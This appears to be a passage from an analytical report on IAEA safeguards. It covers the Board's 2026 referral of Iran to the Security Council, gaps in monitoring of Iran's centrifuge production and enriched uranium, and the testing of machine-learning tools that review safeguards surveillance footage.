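The Board argued that nuclear material from Iran's program might still exist, though Iran could reasonably object that the program was over 20 years old. The IAEA could not tell whether Iran had used the material up, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards, so the breach still left a gap in the accounts.

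### Fifteen months before the referral

In June 2025 the Board put off reporting Iran, saying it would settle the "timing and content" of the report later, as it had in 2005. The delay was almost 15 months, compared with a little over four the first time.

The resolution's sponsors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, gave their reasons in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said many members had wanted to give Iran time to change course, and that the Board had deferred the report again in September 2025, November 2025, March 2026 and June 2026.

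This is the sponsors' own account and is probably incomplete. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which lost access to the damaged plants. The sponsors also regarded six old Security Council resolutions on Iran as back in force from September 28, 2025, which gave them other means of pressure and made a new report less urgent.

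In November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a text that accepted that view of the old resolutions. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which has the same title as the June text, asked the Director General to report on Iran before every quarterly meeting and to send the reports to the Security Council at the same time. The Council was therefore already receiving the technical information, though not a formal report of non-compliance.

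By June 2026 the United States and Iran were holding talks, and Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) pointed out that a new resolution could complicate them. The Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to account for its uranium and let inspectors check it. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), also warned that the Board was ready to make the overdue report.

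The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on September 9, 2026, the same day it closed the Syrian case. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Membership of the Board changes once a year, after the General Conference in September, so the same 35 members sat on the Board for the votes of November, June and September. From November to September, support rose by four and abstentions fell by four, apparently because some governments that had abstained now voted in favor.

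The table compares the Board's decisions. None of them depended mainly on what a safeguards camera had recorded.

| Case | Main evidence | Who interpreted it | What the Board did | For–against–abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | Age of plutonium traces, refused special inspection | IAEA staff and laboratories; US officials for satellite images | Found non-compliance, reported it at once | 28–2–4 |
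| South Korea, November 2004 | South Korea's own admission, checked on site | IAEA staff | Expressed serious concern, made no finding | No vote |
| Iran, September 2005 | Samples, inspections and admissions from 2003 | IAEA staff | Found non-compliance, postponed the report | 22–1–12 |
| Iran, February 2006 | The same, plus renewed enrichment work | IAEA staff | Reported Iran | 27–3–5 |
| Syria, June 2011 | Uranium particles, satellite images, intelligence | IAEA staff and other governments | Found non-compliance, reported it at once | 17–6–11 |
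| Iran, June 2025 | Uranium particles at undeclared sites | IAEA staff | Found non-compliance, postponed the report | 19–3–11 |
| Iran, September 2026 | The 2025 finding, plus lost access to declared material | IAEA staff | Reported Iran | 23–3–8 |

### Is the Board a political body?

In a joint statement on the day of the referral, quoted by Arms Control Today, Iran, Russia and China said that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

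The claim about the legal basis is weak, because Article XII.C obliges the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, and it had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. A stronger complaint is that the Board is selective. It made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea, an American ally that had enriched uranium in secret, and in 2005 it found Iran in non-compliance over breaches it had known about since 2003. Both decisions depended on more than the technical facts.

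Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, also denied any non-compliance and said that what the Board called non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The strikes cannot explain the original finding, which the Board made the day before they began. That finding is easy to confuse with the later dispute over refused inspections, and even Arms Control Today wrote that the Board had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 because of the refusals.

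Iran's argument is stronger for the bombed plants. Najafi says that safe access to them is "materially impossible" while the fighting continues. The four Western governments answer that the IAEA sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away and that its inspectors are ready to return. But a site without radiation hazards can still be dangerous if it may soon be bombed again. Iran's case is weaker for its other plants. According to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran had also withheld information and access at facilities that had not been attacked, except the Bushehr power plant.

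Supporters of the referral see the Board as the only body with the authority to turn a technical finding into an accusation. A laboratory can establish that uranium particles came from processed material, and the Secretariat can judge Iran's explanation not credible, but neither can decide on behalf of the IAEA's members that Iran has broken a treaty commitment. That decision has to come from a body answerable to governments, because governments will have to act on it. The four sponsors told the Board, referring to Grossi and his staff, "They have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same." In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union told the Board that the Statute required the report and that the Board's credibility depended on it.

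But the sponsors cannot easily claim that the Board was simply carrying out a legal duty. By their own account, it postponed a "mandatory" report for more than a year in the hope that Iran would cooperate, so the report was also a bargaining tool. Article XII.C allows such a delay because it sets no deadline. A deadline would make the Board's treatment of States more uniform, but it might also discourage members from making a finding, because a referral would have to follow.

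Politics have mostly affected what the Board did with the evidence and when. In the cases described here, the Board did not accuse a State that the Secretariat had cleared, and the excavations in Syria confirmed the finding that had the least support. The Board's doubtful decisions have been those where it held back. Cooperation seems to have counted for more than the size of the breach. South Korea cooperated and avoided a finding, while North Korea, Syria under Assad and Iran refused to answer questions or open sites. In 2026 Syria's new government handed over tonnes of undeclared uranium, and the Board thanked it. This gives States a good reason to admit past breaches, although the Board must also judge whether a State has cooperated enough.

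Russia and China have not been consistent either. They voted to report Iran over undeclared activities in 2006 and voted against doing so in 2026. They could point out that the United States had since left the 2015 nuclear deal and bombed safeguarded sites. Both are serious objections to American policy, but they have little to do with how the uranium got to Turquzabad.

### After the referral

The Director General had to send the Security Council the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Council took up the matter on October 27 after voting 11 to 2 to put it on the agenda, with Russia and China opposed and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Russia and China could not block the vote because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. The veto would apply to new sanctions, so the referral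 has so far had little practical effect. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, had called the referral "an exercise in futility" for this reason.

Members of the UN Security Council disagreed on whether the case was still open. Russia said the Council had no procedural basis for discussing it because the matter had closed in October 2025. Iran gave the date as October 18, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired. The United States treated the older sanctions as binding and said it would work with other members on a mechanism to monitor them, according to Báo Mới's *Hội đồng Bảo an LHQ tranh luận về chương trình hạt nhân*. The IAEA's Board had taken the Western side on this legal question in November 2025, when it asked for reports under the old resolutions.

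On November 13, 2026, the IAEA reported that it still could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes Grossi's proposal for gradual steps toward the return of inspectors. Iran had told the agency that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

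At the Board's meeting the following week, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and urged it to let the inspectors back in (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Press accounts of the meeting mention no new resolution. Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On November 29 Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel, citing Iranian state media (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Both sides still held the positions they had held before the referral.

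## Iran, 2021–2026: equipment without inspectors

Long before the dispute over the bombed sites, IAEA cameras recorded in Iranian workshops for more than 15 months under an arrangement with Iran that did not let the agency view the images.

The cameras dated from the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in which Iran accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief. Ordinary safeguards cover nuclear material, but the deal also let the IAEA monitor heavy water, uranium ore concentrate and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. A centrifuge contains no nuclear material when it leaves the workshop, but a State with spare ones could install them in a secret plant. The IAEA therefore tracked two parts that are hard to make: the rotor tube, which spins, and the bellows, a flexible joint between sections of tube.

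The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments step by step in May 2019, and on February 23, 2021, it stopped observing them altogether and stopped applying its additional protocol.

### Recordings under seal

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the compromise that followed. The extra equipment would keep running, the IAEA would service it every three months, and the data would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA would get the recordings and could use them to fill the gap in its records. Ordinary safeguards cameras were not part of this arrangement, and inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly.

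Under terms agreed in September 2021, the storage media carried both IAEA and Iranian seals, according to the IAEA (2021). Neither side could open them without the other finding out. This left Iran with something to bargain with while preserving the IAEA's chance of a complete record.

Until then, inspectors could not use the recordings for surveillance review. If a camera recorded a crate of rotor tubes leaving a workshop in March, no inspector could ask about it in April. Inspectors also had to wait to see what the old film cameras had recorded, but they could develop the film after a visit.

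In early 2022, Iran moved its machines for making centrifuge parts from one workshop to a location at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Inspectors found the IAEA's seals on the machines intact and could tell at once that nobody was using them. A new workshop in Isfahan had cameras instead of seals, and the IAEA could not confirm whether production had started there because it had no access to the recordings (Crisis Group quotes the report). On April 12 the IAEA finished installing cameras at Natanz too, then removed the seals because Iran wanted to start production the next day (IAEA 2022). The cameras collected more information than the seals, but without access to the recordings, the IAEA could no longer tell whether the Natanz machines were running.

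### Karaj

The machines had come from a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where the IAEA had four cameras. On June 23, 2021, an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the building. Iran took down all four cameras and did not let inspectors examine them until September 4. Bloomberg (2021), which had seen the IAEA's report, wrote that one camera was in pieces, another had severe damage and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

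Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the records. Grossi doubted this and called the disappearance "very strange", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. An explosion could destroy a memory card, but the inspectors found other parts of the same camera, and Iran had controlled the wreckage for ten weeks. Neither the IAEA nor Iran could prove what had happened to the card.

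The IAEA told Iran that inspectors had to replace the cameras before Iran made any more rotor tubes at the workshop. Iran turned inspectors away once in September and twice in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, and allowed new cameras only in December. The IAEA could not be certain that Iran had made nothing before then. The gap lasted almost six months, and the missing card may also have held pictures from before the sabotage.

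The IAEA concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of rotor and bellows production, even if Iran handed over everything else. It still expected the surviving recordings to show whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the available information. That would have been weaker assurance, because a declaration can be consistent with a record that has a six-month gap.

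### Why the IAEA could not restore the record

On June 8, 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the monitoring equipment that its safeguards agreement did not require. Over the next three days, IAEA inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, and left the equipment and its data in Iran under IAEA seals. Iran was right that the agreement did not require these devices, but removing them ended the recording and the IAEA's hope of reading the stored data soon.

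Grossi gave the IAEA three to four weeks to get the equipment running again. He said missing that window would be a "fatal blow", World Nuclear News reported in *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. A short gap limits how much a workshop can make without anyone knowing. If Iran's workshops could produce ten rotor tubes a day (an invented figure), at most 280 tubes would be in doubt after four weeks, but more than 2,600 by the end of February 2023, after almost nine months.

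Even a few hundred centrifuges matter. In 12 weeks, 332 advanced centrifuges at Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, produced 19.2 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 60 percent. The gas contained about 13 kilograms of uranium, of which nearly 8 were uranium-235. At that rate they would produce a significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in about nine months. They started from uranium that Iran had already enriched to 5 percent, so a hidden plant would also have needed a supply of 5 percent enriched uranium.

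The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 28, 2023) treated the period with sealed recordings and the period with none separately. For the months up to June 2022, inspectors could check that the recordings were genuine and complete, compare them with Iran's declarations and ask for production records. For the months afterwards, they had no recordings to check. The IAEA said it would have to set a new baseline, which means counting what Iran had and starting again from there.

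A new baseline cannot reveal items that were moved elsewhere before inspectors counted. If, for example, Iran had made 5,000 rotor tubes, moved 1,000 to a secret store and declared the other 4,000, inspectors would count 4,000, matching the declaration. The IAEA therefore wrote that it could not rule out that Iran's earlier production had been "significantly higher" than it had observed at the declared locations.

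Uranium is easier to check after a monitoring gap than centrifuge production, because a missing quantity shows up in the material balance. Centrifuge production can be checked this way only if someone also tracks the raw material. The IAEA could not track it, because Iran had been making rotor tubes from carbon fiber that was not under continuous IAEA surveillance.

Later in 2023 the IAEA (2023) sought special arrangements with Iran to fill some of the gaps and "minimize the margin of error". This was a realistic goal, but much more modest than the unbroken record the sealed recordings were supposed to preserve. The IAEA has still not regained access to the workshops.

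### The unannounced inspection at Fordow

Inspectors still had access to Fordow, and in January 2023 they found something there that Iran had not declared. The plant had two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each. A cascade is a group of centrifuges connected by pipes so that each stage enriches the gas a little further. In November 2022 Iran had told the IAEA that it would connect the two cascades to produce uranium enriched to 60 percent, and inspectors had checked the arrangement. The IAEA then inspected the plant more often.

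According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), a short report dated February 1, inspectors arrived without notice on January 21 and saw that the connection between the cascades was substantially different from the one Iran had declared. Iran said it had made the change on January 16, after an unannounced inspection that day.

The feed was still uranium enriched to 5 percent and the product was still enriched to 60 percent, so inspectors who checked only the declared inputs and outputs would have had little reason to suspect a change. To detect it, they had to know what the pipework should look like and notice the difference. The IAEA told Iran that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. In a note that the IAEA circulated, Iran called the change a technical issue that the operator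 had explained in detail. The operator may have seen it that way, but the IAEA designs its checks around the declared layout, so it needs to know about such changes beforehand.

The next day inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the plant draws off its product. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, close to the 90 percent or so that weapons designers prefer. Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent.

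The particles showed that some uranium in the plant had reached that level, but not how much, or whether Iran had intended it. Iran attributed them to "unintended fluctuations" that occurred when it started producing 60 percent uranium in November or when it changed a feed cylinder. This is physically plausible, since a cascade temporarily enriches gas further when less of it flows through.

The IAEA then sampled the cylinder that had collected the plant's 60 percent product since November, and found that the enrichment was still no higher than 60 percent. If Iran had put several kilograms of much richer uranium into that cylinder, the average would have been noticeably higher, but adding 100 grams at 83.7 percent to 13 kilograms at 60 percent would raise it by less than 0.2 percentage points. The sample also could not show whether anyone had drawn off gas into a different container. In May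 2023 the IAEA reported that Iran's explanation was not inconsistent with the information it had received, and that it had no further questions at that stage.

Each method dealt with a different part of the problem. The inspectors found the changed pipes within five days but did not know what the change had produced. The swipe samples picked up a brief or tiny event that no inspector could have seen, but the IAEA needed several weeks to get the results and question Iran. The cylinder sample showed that a large accumulation at Fordow was unlikely. The enrichment monitor that Iran had sent into storage in 2022 would not have helped, because it had been at Natanz.

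The IAEA said the episode showed it could detect changes in Iran's plants in a timely manner. The claim is fair for Fordow, where inspectors had access and were coming more often than usual. But Iran had made the change within hours of an inspection, and the inspectors discovered it only because they came back without warning.

### After the strikes

On June 12, 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA asked to see it immediately and Iran agreed, but Israel's attacks began the next day and the IAEA cancelled the visit. It still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

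Iran wrote to the IAEA on June 13 that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. According to the IAEA, Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded facility. By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

The last figure for Iran's most sensitive material is also for June 13, 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, in the gas form that centrifuges use. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the IAEA calculated the rest from Iran's information and the plants' past operation. The total contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Libnanews (2026) rightly calls it a historical stock rather than a current inventory, although press reports often treat it as what Iran has now.

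Inspectors returned to Iran after the first attacks, but never to a facility the attacks had damaged. The table shows where they could go, based on IAEA reports and, for September 2026, Hürriyet Daily News.

| Period | Where the IAEA carried out inspections |
|---|---|
| June 13 to late August 2025 | Nowhere |
| Late August to mid-November 2025 | The Bushehr power plant and four facilities in Tehran |
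| Mid-November 2025 to February 27, 2026 | The other undamaged facilities, except a power plant in the early stages of construction |
| February 28 to the end of May 2026 | Nowhere, because of new American and Israeli attacks |
| June 1–3, 2026 | Bushehr |
| September 2026 | Bushehr |

By late February 2026, IAEA inspectors had visited every undamaged facility in Iran that held nuclear material. Inspections have been limited to Bushehr only since February 28. On June 8, Grossi told the Board that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of all the material at the bombed sites (IAEA (2026)). The Jerusalem Post reported him as saying that the agency had been "completely blind" about the Iranian program since at least June 2025, which is accurate for the enriched uranium at those sites but overstated for the program as a whole.

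The IAEA has used satellite images in the meantime. They showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz in March 2026, and severe damage to a heavy water plant later that month. In February they had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The vehicles could have been clearing rubble, bringing in equipment or taking the uranium away, and these activities would look much the same from above. Grossi reported in February that without access the IAEA could not confirm "the nature and purpose" of activities at the damaged plants. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in.

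At Chornobyl in 2022, the IAEA restored the data link and could recover what its equipment had stored, but at the bombed plants in Iran, inspectors would first have to find out which seals and cameras survived. An intact seal on a cylinder would save a great deal of work. Without intact seals, inspectors would have to measure all the material they could reach, and some material may be under collapsed buildings.

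### "Unable to conclude"

In March 2026 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could not give assurances that Iran had not diverted declared material at the damaged facilities (IAEA (2026)). Accordingly, in its Safeguards Statement for 2025, the IAEA drew a conclusion on only part of Iran's declared material, excluding the material at the damaged sites. The Board discussed the full report behind the statement in June.

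In its November 13 report, the IAEA went further and withheld that assurance for Iran's declared material as a whole, not only at the damaged facilities. The February and June reports had called the lack of access a matter of proliferation concern, and the November report, as quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, called it a "serious" one.

None of this means that the IAEA has found diversion. The uranium could still be in the tunnels, buried at Fordow, or moved to a new store to protect it from bombs. Some could have leaked out when the bombs hit. Moving it without telling the IAEA would break the reporting rules, but would not necessarily take it out of peaceful use. Diversion is also possible, and the IAEA has no measurement that would distinguish it from the other possibilities.

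The formula in the discussion of State evaluation gives the same result. If the IAEA has no chance of detecting diversion, finding none leaves the probability of diversion unchanged. Seventeen months without access to the enriched uranium therefore provide no reassurance, but the IAEA's inability to reach a conclusion is not evidence of diversion either.

Iran's refusal to let inspectors in is a separate piece of evidence, and its weight depends on how often an innocent State would refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of diversion was 10 percent beforehand and that a State diverting material would always refuse. If only 5 percent of innocent States would also refuse, a refusal would raise the chance of diversion to 69 percent. If 80 percent of innocent States would refuse after being bombed, it would raise the chance to only about 12 percent. This is why a refusal was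 stronger evidence of diversion at Karaj in 2021 than it is at Fordow now. A refusal is still some evidence at the undamaged plants, where Iran has less reason to keep inspectors away.

The Board can act against Iran under paragraph 19 of the model agreement even if the IAEA is only "unable to conclude" whether material was diverted. An inconclusive finding also doesn't mean the situation is safe. By the IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, verification was already overdue in July 2025.

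Even a full inspection might not settle the question. One significant quantity is about 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent enrichment, so inspectors would have to account for more than nine-tenths of the 440.9 kilograms to bring the missing amount below that. If they found 380 kilograms, the IAEA would have to judge whether bombs could have destroyed or scattered the other 61. No seal or camera record could settle that, and Iran would have to supply most of the explanation.

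### Iran's security objection

In a letter of February 2, 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threat of attack continued, and said they would conflict with its essential security considerations. The obvious practical worry behind these general terms is that an inspector's findings about where the uranium is, and which tunnels are still usable, could help the United States or Israel choose targets for another attack.

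Iran has a reason to worry about where its data goes. In November 2025 the Board requested quarterly reports on the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and these reports also go to the Security Council. The United States has a seat on both bodies and had bombed three of Iran's nuclear sites a few months earlier. A government in Iran's position could reasonably hesitate to supply this information, even if it had nothing to hide.

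The argument is weaker as a reason to refuse all access. Iran cannot show that inspections led to the earlier attacks, and other countries have their own satellites and intelligence services. The IAEA reported on the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels on February 27, 2026, one day before the new strikes, but it relied on images that anyone could buy. Secrecy has not protected the sites either. Iran says the new enrichment plant at Isfahan came under attack, although it never told the IAEA exactly where the plant was.

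On February 3, Grossi replied that Iran could not make cooperation under the safeguards agreement conditional on the removal of perceived threats. He had also said the IAEA was ready to take Iran's security concerns into account. The IAEA offered to examine the new plant's design documents at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization instead of on site.

A narrower reporting rule could meet part of the objection. Inspectors could measure the uranium and report only the total to the Board, while the Secretariat kept the exact locations to itself. The model agreement already limits the specific information the Board receives to what the IAEA needs to do its work. The Board would have to give up its request for locations, and Iran would have to trust the Secretariat to keep them secret. Press accounts of the November report mention no date that Iran has accepted for the inspectors'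 return.

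## 2020–2026: machine learning in surveillance review

The IAEA has too few surveillance images from Iran, but at many other plants its inspectors have more than they can comfortably review. The Department of Safeguards raised the problem of excess footage with outside experts in Vienna in January 2020. According to the IAEA's report on that meeting, *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, surveillance review is important but tedious, because most footage is static and events of interest are infrequent. The Department expected its new cameras to provide better data for algorithms, but possibly also more work for inspectors.

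*Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira, 2022) reported that a growing number of facilities needed analysis in real time or close to it, which inspectors could hardly deliver with their existing methods. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* holds the IAEA's budget at zero nominal growth, so inflation reduces what it can buy while demand for the agency's services rises.

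### How a network finds a cask

Motion detection, the older method, flags a picture when enough pixels change. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, learns from examples instead. Staff draw a box around every cask in a set of surveillance pictures. The network predicts where the casks are, and training software compares each prediction with the boxes and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can find casks in pictures outside the training set. It gives each cask a box and a score, and the review software flags the picture if a score is above a set threshold.

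A convolutional network, the usual type for single pictures, applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can recognize a cask equally well wherever it appears. A single picture does not show which way the cask is moving. To classify an activity, such as a cask entering a pond, developers can use a recurrent network, which processes a series of pictures in order.

The two methods fail in different situations. The table assumes that the network has learned to find only casks.

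| What happens in view of the camera | Motion detection | Network trained on casks |
|---|---|---|
| A worker walks past | Flags it | Does not flag it |
| A cask crosses the hall | Flags it | Flags it and marks the cask |
| A cask stands still for a week | Flags its arrival only | Finds it in every picture |
| The lights go out | Flags it | Finds no cask, so does not flag it |
| Someone removes a small container of an unfamiliar type | Flags it if enough pixels change | Probably does not flag it |

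The last two rows matter most to an inspector who suspects diversion. Someone could deliberately cause darkness to make the surveillance fail, and anyone stealing material has good reason to avoid the usual cask. The IAEA's Next Generation Surveillance Review software (NGSR), which is replacing GARS, still includes motion detection, so an inspector can use both methods.

Researchers have also tried a network that needs no labeled pictures. It learns what is normal for one camera and predicts the next few pictures, and the software flags pictures that differ greatly from the prediction. This could catch an unfamiliar container, but it could also flag new scaffolding. Saimir Baci, who spoke at the 2020 workshop about his experience in the autonomous driving industry, said that algorithms still had trouble telling an anomaly from a new kind of normal behavior.

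### From the server to the inspector

A neural network takes time to process months of pictures, so an inspector who started it from the review program might wait a long time. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed running it on remotely transmitted pictures as they reached IAEA headquarters.

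The IAEA has since built this system. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes dedicated servers that search incoming pictures for cask movements and send the results to NGSR, which flags them as events. NGSR can also create a report template that lists the predefined activities found. The inspector then interprets the events.

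If the network detects a cask leaving the pond, the server can record the event within hours. But if the inspector starts the review six weeks later, the IAEA learns of an undeclared transfer no sooner than it would have with motion detection. To learn of transfers sooner as well as save labor, the IAEA would have to check events soon after they arrive.

At a plant without a remote link, the servers cannot start early, but the network could still reduce the number of pictures to check.

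### Tests on spent-fuel casks

The developers started with casks because reviewing their movements takes inspectors a lot of time. The 2021 project covered CANDU and light-water reactors and their dry stores. Many such facilities are under safeguards. The 2024 system focused on CANDU plants.

In 2021 the convolutional network reached a mean average precision of 92.9 percent on 475 surveillance images. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* describes these test images as random and reports a training set of roughly 1,900 images. The figures fit the common practice of using 80 percent of a collection for training and 20 percent for testing.

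Mean average precision combines recall, the share of real casks that the network finds, and precision, the share of its detections that really are casks. If the pictures contain 100 casks and the network marks 95 objects, 90 of them casks, its recall is 90 percent and its precision about 95 percent. Lowering the detection threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and mean average precision is the average of that area across object types. A result of 92.9 percent is good, but the share of casks missed depends on the threshold that the IAEA chooses and is not necessarily 7.1 percent.

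An inspector also cares more about movements than individual pictures. The IAEA sets its cameras to take at least two pictures of any movement. The network's errors on those pictures are unlikely to be independent, because a crane that hides half the cask in one picture may well hide it in the next. If the network had a 10 percent chance of missing the cask in each of two pictures, it would therefore probably miss the whole movement more often than the 1 percent of the time expected from independent errors.

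Another problem is that the test images were chosen at random. Surveillance pictures taken minutes apart can be almost identical, so if neighboring pictures from one camera ended up in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than real use. The result also doesn't show how the network would perform at a plant that was not in its training data, where the casks may be similar but the walls, cranes, lighting and camera angles differ. A stricter test would train the network on six plants and test it on a seventh, then repeat this with a different plant left out each time.

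The developers reported that smaller training sets worked nearly as well, which suggests that the IAEA could adapt a network to a new plant without labeling thousands of pictures. They also had initial success with a recurrent network that indicated when casks entered or left a pool in video clips.

Thomas, Pollack and colleagues called the newer system's detection accuracy in tests "far superior" to that of motion detection. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't show how many casks each method missed. In the earlier illustration, motion detection flagged 648 pictures, of which 30 showed casks. A network that flagged only 32 pictures, including 29 of those 30, would make 4 errors where motion detection made 618. Almost any general measure of accuracy would favor the network, even though it would have missed a picture of a cask that motion detection flagged.

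### Use in Canada and Japan

By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized its deep-learning analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reported a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spent on review but gave no figure. Seven is a small share of the places the IAEA safeguards, although many of those have no cameras.

Canada was a sensible place to start because similar spent-fuel casks repeatedly make similar journeys there, giving developers plenty of examples. According to Kanasewich's *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, the country has 19 CANDU reactors, and the IAEA monitors their spent-fuel loadings and transfers with what it calls an equipment-based approach. The supporting equipment is still incomplete. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA finished installing cameras at one site and settled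 the equipment specifications for one of three dry stores, while talks about costs and funding continued elsewhere.

The IAEA also plans to add the European Commission's Next Generation Model Training tool to NGSR. The tool's object-detection algorithm is meant to complement the IAEA's own. If each algorithm missed 5 percent of casks and their misses were independent, both would miss the same cask 0.25 percent of the time. The benefit would be much smaller if both were trained on the same pictures, because they would tend to miss the same casks.

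### From 700 events to 11

Euratom already uses the Commission's tool. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, developed it with Euratom's inspectors, who review footage from EU installations in a video room in Luxembourg. The inspectors trained the tool to identify periods when relevant activities may have occurred. The models first get quick training on limited data, then lengthy testing and validation with the inspectors.

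The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (May 2026) reports that the tool can cut the events needing focused manual review from 700 in six months to 11 while still spotting "everything that matters". It does not say how many real events the test contained, how many the tool missed, or whether the 700 came from one camera, one plant or several.

The reduction alone does not measure how many relevant events the tool missed. Suppose 10 of the 700 events were real cask transfers. The tool could have selected 11 events that included all 10 transfers or only 8 of them, and the reduction would be 98 percent either way.

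To find out, someone has to check the 689 events that the tool set aside. At one minute each, this would take about eleven and a half hours, which is quite manageable for a test. The harder problem is collecting enough real events. If the tool misses a share p of them, the chance that it finds all of n independent events is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 percent of real events, inspectors need to test it on 299 real events without a miss. A tool with a 1 percent miss rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing that test. If the tool misses one event, they need 473.

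Even if all 11 selected events were real and the tool missed none, the test would only rule out miss rates above about 24 percent. The table shows how long it would take to rule out lower rates at a plant with the same pace of 22 real events a year.

| Miss rate to rule out, with 95 percent confidence | Real events needed, with none missed | Time at 22 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 11 | 6 months |
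| 10% | 29 | 1.3 years |
| 5% | 59 | 2.7 years |
| 1% | 299 | 14 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 136 years |

The inspectorates can collect enough events faster by combining results from several plants, or by running the tool on old footage that inspectors have already reviewed. Fourteen plants at this pace would supply 299 events in a year, but the result would be an average, and the tool could perform much worse at one badly lit plant. A test on old footage can only count the casks that inspectors found the first time, so it would not reveal a cask that both they and the tool had missed.

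None of this measures how well the tool would detect diversion, because almost all the real events are ordinary transfers that the operator declared and had no reason to hide. Someone diverting fuel might use another container, work in poor light or keep the load behind a crane. A tool that found 299 of 299 ordinary transfers could still miss a diversion like that.

The IAEA could test for this by asking operators to stage unusual movements, ideally with containers that the developers had not seen. Simulated pictures would be cheaper. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) lists simulations and digital twins (computer models of real plants) as sources of surveillance data. But simulated pictures may be cleaner than real ones, and they can show only the tricks their designers have thought of.

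Sokolov, who works in the Department of Safeguards, also noted the need to penalize false negatives, or missed events. Developers can do this in training by making a missed cask count for, say, 20 times as much as a false alarm. They can also lower the threshold for selecting events afterward. If Euratom's tool selected 60 events instead of 11, inspectors would spend about an hour on them every six months instead of 11 minutes, but they would still avoid more than ten and a half hours of the original review. Selecting more events would therefore lower the risk of a miss while giving up little of the time saved.

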